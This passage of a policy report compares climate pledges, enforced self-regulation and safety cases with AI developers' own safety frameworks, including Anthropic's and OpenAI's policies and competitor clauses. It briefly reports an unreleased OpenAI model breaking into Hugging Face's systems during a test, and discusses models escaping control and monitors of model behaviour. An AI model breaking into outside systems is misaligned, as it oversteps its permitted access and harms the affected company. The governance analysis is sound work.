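In a demanding agreement, w is 1. If four countries join, each cuts 4 and the outsider cuts 1, for a total of 17. Each member pays 8 and is left with 9. If one member left, the remaining three would cut 3 each and the two outsiders 1 each, so the total would fall to 11. The country that left would pay only 0.5 and be left with 10.5, so it leaves. Three is the largest group that no member gains by leaving, and it produces 11 units of cuts worldwide.

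If w is 0.4, all five countries join and cut 2.6 each, for a total of 13. Each ends up with 9.62, compared with 9.3 if it left, so all of them stay. The weaker agreement produces larger total cuts than the demanding one because every country joins. But if w were only 0.1, each country would cut 1.4 and the total would be 7, less than under the demanding agreement.

The result depends on how much countries worry that others will reject a poor offer. But under the Paris Agreement, no government can reject another's pledge. A disappointed government can only complain, hold back its own next pledge or refuse to cooperate on something else. If that threat is weak, w could be closer to 0.1 than to 0.4. The pledges that Hooijschuur and colleagues found to be weaker than current policies suggest the lower value. Harstad's model explains well why so many countries joined the agreement, but less well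 why they would keep raising their pledges.

### Did cheaper technology do the work?

Supporters of the agreement usually point to how much the outlook has improved since 2015. According to the UNFCCC's November 2025 update, the pledges imply that emissions in 2035 will be 12% below the 2019 level, whereas before the agreement they were expected to rise by 20 to 48%. The draft text from Antalya credited the agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, "according to some projections", to about 2.6°C.

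These comparisons use a pessimistic baseline. The UNFCCC took its range of 20 to 48% from three scenarios in which governments adopt very moderate climate policies or none. Some governments already had climate policies before 2015 and would probably have added more, so part of the apparent gain comes from the choice of baseline.

According to UNEP's 2026 summary, solar and wind power have also repeatedly outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than predicted. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all the growth in global demand in 2025, with India and China building renewables at record speed. Both are among the countries whose pledges are probably weaker than their current policies. A pledge that a country will easily beat cannot be holding its emissions down. Commenting on UNEP's findings, the climate scientist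 Joeri Rogelj (2026) noted that the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically chosen targets much weaker than current trends.

The agreement may still have had an indirect effect by convincing investors that demand for clean energy would last, which would have helped make it cheaper. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies have real effects on emissions, and the pledges may have contributed to some of those policies. But solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades before 2015, with the help of German subsidies and Chinese factories. Cheap technology can also lead to ambitious pledges, since governments more readily promise what they already expect to happen. The two explanations therefore predict much the same global trends.

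Weak pledges do less damage here than they might where a single failure could be catastrophic, because one country's extra emissions cuts can offset another's shortfall. The most useful cases for judging whether review works are countries that have promised more than they are on course to deliver. Brazil is one, according to Hooijschuur and colleagues. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 31% in 2024, but this followed a change of government in 2023, so the pledge is not the obvious cause. Better evidence would be a government tightening its policies because a review had shown it falling behind, with no election or drop in prices to explain the change.

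## Rules a firm writes for itself and a regulator enforces

Under enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite proposed in 1982, a firm writes its own rules and a regulator can reject them. Governments have no such power over each other's climate pledges. Ayres and Braithwaite included an expanded version of the proposal in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

### How enforced self-regulation works

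The agency hears from citizens' groups and other interested parties, then checks each firm's draft rules against the legislature's minimum standards. The firm polices itself through an internal compliance group, and government inspectors mainly audit that group, including how often its findings lead to discipline. Firms too small to afford a compliance group still get ordinary inspections, and they can adopt a standard set of rules instead of writing their own.

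Braithwaite expected the rules companies wrote for themselves to be more precise than the state's. Most countries required companies to publish "true and fair" accounts, a standard so broad that an accused company could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its accounts. A single detailed rulebook could not replace that standard, because it would not suit both a bank and a backyard business. If each company wrote its own detailed accounting rules and an agency approved them, a prosecutor would only need to show that the company had broken them.

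Parts of this design already existed. American coal mines submitted plans for supporting their roofs, which officials had to approve. At the Vanhoose Coal Company, a departure from the approved plan led to a roof fall that killed one miner and injured another, and a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison. The carmaker Chrysler departed from specifications in its own application for an emissions certificate. It argued that its cars still met the federal limits, but an appeal court upheld the penalties. A firm can therefore be held to what it wrote even where the general standard would allow more.

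Mine safety officials told Braithwaite that most individual plans took only a couple of days of staff time to approve. About 90% of dust control plans were agency questionnaires that the company had filled in. This saved time, but a completed questionnaire is closer to a menu than to a rule the firm wrote for itself.

Quick approval is also risky when a plan is unusual. Airlines write the operating procedures for each new route, such as the altitude of the approach, and the national aviation authority approves them. An Air New Zealand sightseeing flight crashed in Antarctica with 257 people aboard, and the inquiry examined breaches of such rules on minimum safe altitude. Braithwaite thought inadequate scrutiny of the route was partly responsible. An authority can safely approve a standard New York to London route quickly, but it needs to recognise when a proposal is unusual.

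Whether approved rules become stricter over time depends on what the agency compares them with. Braithwaite suggested using the safest firms as the benchmark. Five of the 20 largest American coal producers had fewer than six lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours worked, while Westmoreland Coal had 21 in its underground mines. The agency could reject any plan that it did not expect to bring a company's rate below six. Repeating this at each review could keep raising the standard. The burden would fall mainly on the more dangerous companies, so the safest ones would have less reason to hide how well they could do.

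### Plans that nobody has to approve

Enforced self-regulation is a strict form of management-based regulation, Coglianese and Lazer's term for rules that require a management process. Other forms do not require official approval of the firm's plan, or do not require the firm to follow it.

| Scheme | Who checks the plan before use | Must the firm follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's proposal | Regulator | Yes |
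| British offshore safety cases | Regulator | Yes |
| American oil spill plans, as of 1982 | A professional engineer | Yes |
| American fish processing plans | No outside body | Yes |
| Massachusetts plans to reduce toxic chemicals | A state-authorised planner | No |

Canada, unlike the United States, requires fish processors to get their plans approved. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money, since the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few staff to review every plan in advance. Early review is most useful when the law is vague about what a good plan contains, or when firms are likely to treat planning as mere paperwork.

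They recommend management-based rules particularly where firms differ too much for one technical rule and the regulator cannot cheaply measure the harm. With food poisoning, for example, inspectors cannot see microbes on meat, and a factory may have to ship the meat before the laboratory results arrive. The risk of chemical accidents is even harder to measure, because no test can establish in advance that a plant handles its chemicals safely. But the same conditions make it hard for the regulator to tell a good plan from a bad one.

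### Why a firm gains by promising less

If the state punishes firms for breaking rules they wrote themselves, a firm can protect itself by writing fewer and vaguer rules. California's AI law creates the same incentive because it penalises large developers for breaching their own frameworks.

An ammonia depot, for example, might choose between the rules "a second worker will check the hoses before every departure" and "staff will take appropriate care before departure". Even a careful depot occasionally misses a check. Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance each year of proving a breach of the specific rule, but only a 2% chance with the vague one, because the depot can argue about what "appropriate" means. Suppose also that the vague rule leads to more damaged hoses, which cost the depot 4 a year. If the fine is 50, the specific rule costs the depot an average of 10 a year in fines, while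 the vague rule costs 5, made up of 1 in fines and 4 in damaged hoses.

If the regulator must approve the depot's rule, it has a 50% chance of rejecting the vague one, in which case the depot loses 8 through delay and must adopt the specific rule anyway. The last row of the table also adds a general legal duty to operate safely. The expected cost of that duty is 2 for a depot with the specific rule and 12 for a depot with the vague rule, because the latter has more accidents and less proof that it took care.

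| | Submit the specific rule | Submit the vague rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Fine of 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Fine of 50, with approval | 10 | 11.5 |
| Fine of 100, with approval | 20 | 17 |
| Fine of 100, with approval and a general duty | 22 | 24 |

Raising only the fine makes the vague rule more attractive to firms, because the fine falls mostly on those that make specific promises. Approval solves the problem at a fine of 50 but not at 100, so a government that raises the fine may also need to strengthen the review.

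Enforcement can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance of uncovering an improvement that would benefit only the public, and the regulator would make the firm carry it out at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm prefers not to look. A firm that has already found the improvement has a reason to leave it out of the plan.

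The most direct way to address this problem is for the regulator to approve the rules before the firm uses them, but officials then have to notice what is missing from a document that the firm knows much better than they do. Braithwaite admitted that company lawyers would spend more time on the rules than any government employee and would get some loopholes past the agency. His only satisfactory answer was that companies also find loopholes in government rules, which tend to be more complicated.

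The law can also specify which subjects the document must cover. The EPA's chemical accident rules require instructions for starting a process, running it normally and shutting it down in an emergency, among other things. A firm therefore cannot leave out a difficult subject, and Braithwaite would punish a missing rule more severely than a broken one. But the firm can still write a weak rule on a required subject. If the regulator responds by prescribing the rules too, the firm loses the flexibility that justified letting it write them.

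A duty separate from the document helps because the firm cannot weaken it by rewriting the document. British employers, for example, must protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable, whatever their own procedures promise. Such a duty is vague, and prosecutors often use it only after someone has been hurt. It works best alongside specific procedures, which the firm can use to show that it took reasonable care.

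Enforcement can also conflict with honest internal reporting. When the FDA required drug-testing laboratories to set up quality assurance units, companies objected that the units would write less frankly if inspectors could read their findings. The FDA agreed not to request those findings in routine inspections. Braithwaite proposed keeping internal reports confidential only while management acted on them.

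### What happened when governments required plans

The strongest evidence comes from American factories. During the 1990s, 14 states required factories to plan how to control toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants under the laws reduced their total toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their operations to create less pollution in the first place. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which compared states that adopted pollution prevention programmes at different times, also found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

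Comparing states matters because the trend in a single state can mislead. Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999 and partly credited its planning law. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. A remaining weakness of Bennear's study is that plants report their own releases to the federal inventory she used.

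In Massachusetts, a plan could reduce pollution even though the factory was free to ignore it, probably because some improvements also save money and managers had not previously thought it worthwhile to search for them. About 80% of the Massachusetts facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The gains would probably shrink once factories had made the profitable changes, because the law gave them no reason to make the others. A planning law of this kind can therefore improve conduct without driving continued improvement.

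In food safety, the law also requires firms to follow their plans. Since the late 1990s, each American meat plant has had to identify the points where food could become contaminated, set limits for those points and monitor them. Officials examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001. They found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had not fully analysed their hazards.

Government inspectors were present in every meat plant, but they had traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell. They could see whether a plant followed its plan but often lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. The two largest inspection offices expected to take up to five more years to review all their plants' plans. Inspectors visited fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the product line they had chosen to examine was not running, so they could only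 read the paperwork.

Even so, Salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the type of meat. Poor plans may have been better than none, but the government introduced contamination limits and laboratory testing at the same time. The figures compare contamination before and after these changes, so they cannot separate the effect of the plans from that of the limits.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

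On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and 167 people died. The gas had escaped when the night shift started a pump without knowing that workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a permit system that should have warned them, but staff routinely departed from it. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how the platform managed safety.

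Cullen recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation write a safety case, and regulations required this from 1992. A good safety case is a structured argument in which each claim about safety rests on evidence a reader can check. Many of the dead on Piper Alpha had gathered in the accommodation block, where smoke overcame them. A safety case might therefore claim that workers can survive a fire long enough to escape. The argument could be that the shelter keeps out smoke for an hour and evacuation takes 40 minutes, with shelter tests and timed drills as evidence. If a drill takes 70 minutes, the argument fails and the operator has to change something.

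The operator writes the safety case, and the regulator must accept it before the installation can operate. The operator must review it thoroughly at least every five years and submit important changes for acceptance. Independent specialists check that safety-critical equipment is suitable and in good condition, although the operator appoints them. Acceptance gives the regulator a chance to stop a dangerous installation before an accident, but the operator remains responsible if the safety case turns out to be wrong.

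No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the reform worked, because such disasters are rare. If one happened every 20 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of having none in a given 20-year period. If the reform halved the risk, that chance would rise to 61%, so 20 years without a disaster does little to distinguish a successful reform from a useless one. Britain also moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to a specialist safety regulator, and that change may have helped. Smaller gas leaks are common enough to show a trend sooner, but newer equipment and the age of the platforms also affect how often they happen.

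The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, recommended an approach similar to the safety case. But according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that criticises the British system, the commission wanted this approach to supplement stronger prescriptive rules on matters such as well design. Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, found that the United States, Britain and Norway were converging on a mixture of prescriptive rules, management-based rules and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not negligent. None of the three countries relies on the operator's own document alone.

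### A safety case that missed the danger

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades. Between 2001 and 2005, the defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the fleet, with another company, QinetiQ, as the independent adviser.

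Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to the Ministry, and QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The Ministry, which was both the customer and the body judging the safety case, accepted it.

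On paper, the Nimrod had most of the protections needed when a firm writes its own rules, including an independent adviser and official acceptance. They added little because none of the organisations involved properly checked the others' work. The safety case may have made matters worse, since it gave everyone a reason to think someone had examined the problem.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main dangers, with more involvement from the people who operated and maintained the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for what could go wrong.

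### When the firm's employees do the checking

The Boeing 737 MAX is a different kind of case, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the safety rules that the aircraft had to meet. However, the FAA delegated much of the compliance checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. Regulators have delegated work this way for decades, because manufacturers have far more specialists and know their own designs better.

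Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they decided what pilots needed to be told. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022.

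The FAA could reject the design, but that power was of limited use without an accurate description of the design. An approval also covers only what the regulator has examined. If the firm later changes the product, someone has to decide whether the change is important enough to reopen the approval, and Boeing knew much more about its change than the FAA did.

In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of the checkers who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure in their work for the FAA. A 2020 law requires the agency to approve the individuals whom manufacturers choose for these roles and restricts interference with them.

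Braithwaite had foreseen this difficulty. He wanted compliance staff to answer to other compliance staff, who would control their promotion and pay, and he praised drug companies where only the president could overrule the quality control director, and only in writing. He conceded that managers would still make life unpleasant for an awkward inspector, such as by refusing travel requests or assigning a bad office. His main safeguard was a duty on the compliance director to report being overruled. This would help protect a checker who has found a problem from the company, but it would have made no difference with the Nimrod, where the independent adviser had not read the reports.

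## What AI developers' own safety frameworks bind them to

An AI developer's safety framework is a rule the developer writes for itself and can later rewrite. Unlike an offshore safety case, it doesn't need an official's acceptance first. To meet laws such as California's, Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) calls its older, voluntary framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond the law.

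Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later edition, describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the London research group GovAI, the company promised to pause if it could not build those safeguards in time, a promise it has since dropped. OpenAI followed in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to define which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Nobody could penalise a company that broke these promises, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks in the month of the deadline.

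Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, still groups its safety tests under the 2025 framework's three risk categories.

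### Help with biological weapons

All the main developers' frameworks cover the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares five of them.

| Developer and date of text | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon | Anthropic maintains or improves its existing filters, access controls and security |
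| | The model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Anthropic applies protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advises policymakers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model could enable novices to create a known threat | OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release, and tighter security |
| | "Critical": the model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat without human help | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
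| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model could give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe harm | An internal body must accept a safety case before general release; the text recommends a level of security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe would not occur without this particular model | Meta stops development |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | The model fails xAI's standard for release |

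Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar triggers but promise different responses. For a model that could help develop a new weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to steal the model or defeat its safeguards. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. For such a model, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as those it already has. The company reasons that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This split between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises resembles a climate pledge with one unconditional part and another that depends on what other countries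 do.

OpenAI's halt is the more demanding response as written. xAI's standard is the easiest for an outsider to test, since anyone with a list of dangerous questions can count how many the model answers. But the result depends on the questions chosen, and a low score shows only that the model usually refuses to answer. It may still have the knowledge.

### Who decides, and who can change the text

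At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's safety policy, decide whether the assessment of a model's risks is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The two also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

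Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses each model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process. The board can reverse a decision, but unlike Anthropic's board, it does not have to approve changes to the framework before the company adopts them.

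OpenAI's leaders also decide how many people work on the framework. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). At Google DeepMind and Meta, internal bodies also make the decision.

OpenAI has already had to interpret its promise to halt, though in cybersecurity rather than biology. In July 2026, during a test, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, for which its framework prescribes the same halt as in biology. *Pacing model development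 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller-scale training. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

So development slowed but never stopped. This may have complied with OpenAI's text, which requires a halt only once a model has reached the level, and only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself decided when each of those conditions held. The delay still set the company back, although part of it was a response to the break-in and might have happened without any framework. OpenAI also said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced the rewrite 11 days after finding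 that it could not rule out that Astra had become Critical.

A developer can also change a rule it has trouble keeping. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the old deadline led to rushed tests, but under an approved plan of the kind Braithwaite proposed, it would have had to persuade an agency of that.

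### Duties, goals and recommendations

A framework mixes provisions of very different strength, sometimes in the same paragraph.

| Kind of provision | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Whether the report appeared on time |
| Duty left to the developer's judgment | OpenAI will release a High model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether OpenAI gave its reasons, and whether they are convincing |
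| Public goal | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned safety improvements | Whether Anthropic met the goal, missed it or changed it |
| Recommendation to the industry | Anthropic recommends strong security for models that could help develop new weapons | Whether any developer follows it |

Most of the unconditional duties concern procedure. Anthropic must show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, disclose that it has removed material from the public versions, and let departing staff raise safety concerns. About once a year it must hire an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its models are safe enough. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information the public would need to judge the risk, or if the Trust asks for a review.

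The duties that matter most for safety are usually left to judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. OpenAI lists kinds of evidence it might use, such as experts' attempts to get past a model's refusals, but does not specify what result would count as failure. But precise requirements can become outdated, and for that reason Anthropic has repeatedly replaced specific tests and lists of controls with a general demand for a strong argument. It has also acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

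One of Anthropic's provisions works like a comply-or-explain rule. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to that description or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. It should also try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The reports' readers are employees, researchers, journalists and customers, who cannot vote against the directors the way shareholders can under the British governance code.

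### Measuring risk against a rival

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose terrorists have a 1% chance each year of carrying out a biological attack using only the tools available in 2021. One developer then releases a poorly protected model, which raises the chance to 3%, and a second developer releases a similar model, which raises it to 3.2%. The second release added only 0.2 percentage points to the risk that existed just before it, but the two releases together have added 2.2 points since 2021. If ten more developers each add 0.2 points, the chance rises to 5.2%, though each can truthfully call its own contribution small.

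OpenAI uses 2021 tools as the baseline for its High threshold in biology, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay the same when a rival releases something dangerous, whereas a competitor clause makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, that six companies referred to this idea explicitly or implicitly.

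| Company | How a rival's model could matter, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower its recommended security if publicly available models with similar abilities had weaker security. |
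| Meta | A model is critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without it. |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026. Meta's wording makes the comparison with rivals' models part of the threshold. If a rival's model already makes an attack possible, an equally dangerous model from Meta might never count as critical, so Meta would have no safeguard to lower or exception to announce.

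OpenAI's clause is more explicit and sets several conditions for lowering safeguards. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not apply the same conditions to that step. When OpenAI explained its decision on Astra, it relied on its own safeguards and did not cite a rival.

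The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit, since an expensive filter may annoy customers without preventing any attacks if criminals can get the same help from another model. Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning holds only if criminals know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely, because models have different strengths. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second nearly doubles the chance that one escapes.

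A developer may also misjudge its rival. It has to establish that the rival's model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, but companies keep some safeguards secret. Even a company's own models are hard to assess. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues note that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

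### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's current policy contains three promises that depend on competitors, in an appendix.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | It will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
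| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | It will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but will not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" refers to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a model's ability to help with biological weapons would not by itself trigger either promise to delay. Nor do the promises cover the situation Anthropic fears most, in which several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless. The appendix would not require a delay then because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Anthropic says in the policy that it would strongly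 consider pausing in other cases too, but it would decide at its own discretion.

If Anthropic went ahead partly because rivals were imposing similar risks, it would have to publish what it knew about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision and what it had done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Trust would both have to approve the Risk Report. Usually, they only learn of the decision afterwards. Even under this stricter procedure, nobody outside the company's own governance would have to agree.

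### How the clauses could lower or raise safeguards

Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and a score of 100 would mean perfect protection. Developers A, B and C have frameworks, while D has none. The table shows two versions of events from the same starting point.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| **If the frameworks let developers move towards a laxer rival** | | | | |
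| C cites D and cuts its safeguards | 80 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| A and B do the same to avoid losing customers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| **If the frameworks tell developers to match a better rival** | | | | |
| A introduces a better filter | 90 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| B and C adopt similar filters | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 |

In the first version, A, B and C remain more protective than D, so they satisfy that part of OpenAI's clause. Each might also sincerely judge that its change adds little risk. D has unintentionally set the standard for everyone. If D later improved to 60, a developer with OpenAI's clause would have to go above 60 to stay more protective, but that condition alone would not oblige A to return to 80. Williams and colleagues describe both this sudden fall and a slower one, in which each company makes small cuts and nobody tracks the total.

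Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard would work in the opposite direction, and only one developer would need to go first. OpenAI's new monitoring system could test this promise. It checks a model's internal activity for signs of dangerous behaviour, using roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That is expensive, but Anthropic's condition is only that matching the safeguard cost it no more than it costs its competitor. If Anthropic had strong evidence that the system was significantly better than its own, it would have to make a significant effort to match it, though Anthropic itself would decide whether the evidence was strong enough.

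Secrecy makes both kinds of clause harder to apply. A developer that wrongly thinks a rival is careless may remove a safeguard that was preventing harm, while one that wrongly thinks a rival has found something better will mostly waste money.

Neither kind of clause directly improves D, and several real developers were in D's position. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with published frameworks in October 2025, including the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab. They did not list Mistral in France or DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu in China, although Mistral and Zhipu had made the Seoul commitments. Several of these unlisted companies let anyone download their most capable models. Users can strip the safeguards from such models, so these companies are likely candidates for the weaker rival in another company's clause.

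## Whether the AI frameworks have grown stronger or weaker

In September 2023 Anthropic was the only AI developer with a safety framework. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one. This spread is good only if the frameworks still require something of the companies, the companies act on them and the public ends up safer. Any of these can change without the others, since a company may promise less while doing more.

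### Fifteen changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can compare them. The table draws on GovAI's analysis and on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026. The table counts a change as stronger if the new text requires something the old text did not, and as weaker if it permits something the old text prohibited.

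| Version | Change | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research | Stronger | One more ability calls for safeguards |
| | If a model can survive and copy itself without help, Anthropic tests it further but need not strengthen its safeguards | Weaker | The same test result requires less |
| | Replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is well below each threshold | Unclear | Fixed tests can miss new dangers, but outsiders can check them more easily |
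| | Extends the interval between full tests from three months to six | Weaker | A dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer |
| | Lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones | Weaker | The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Stronger | One more ability calls for safeguards |
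| | Drops a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time Anthropic builds models at the current one | Weaker | The tests might come too late |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model | Weaker | The security standard covers fewer thieves |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause and turns stronger future security into a recommendation | Weaker | Anthropic may go ahead where the old text told it to stop |
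| | Introduces Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Stronger | Anthropic must disclose more, including about some unreleased models |
| | Replaces two thresholds for automated AI research with one at the higher level | Weaker | A model that could replace a junior researcher no longer triggers a special safety argument |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Stronger | Someone other than the executives can order a check |
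| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | It covers less deadly weapons but asks more of the model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research | Weaker | AI that merely offsets a slowdown in progress no longer counts |
| | Sends complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff, and requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Unclear | Fewer insiders see everything, but outsiders learn that something is missing |

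Eight of these changes weaken the text and four strengthen it, though they differ greatly in importance. The strengthening changes add dangers to watch for and people to inform. Most of the weakening changes reduce what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model or make it harder for a model to count as dangerous.

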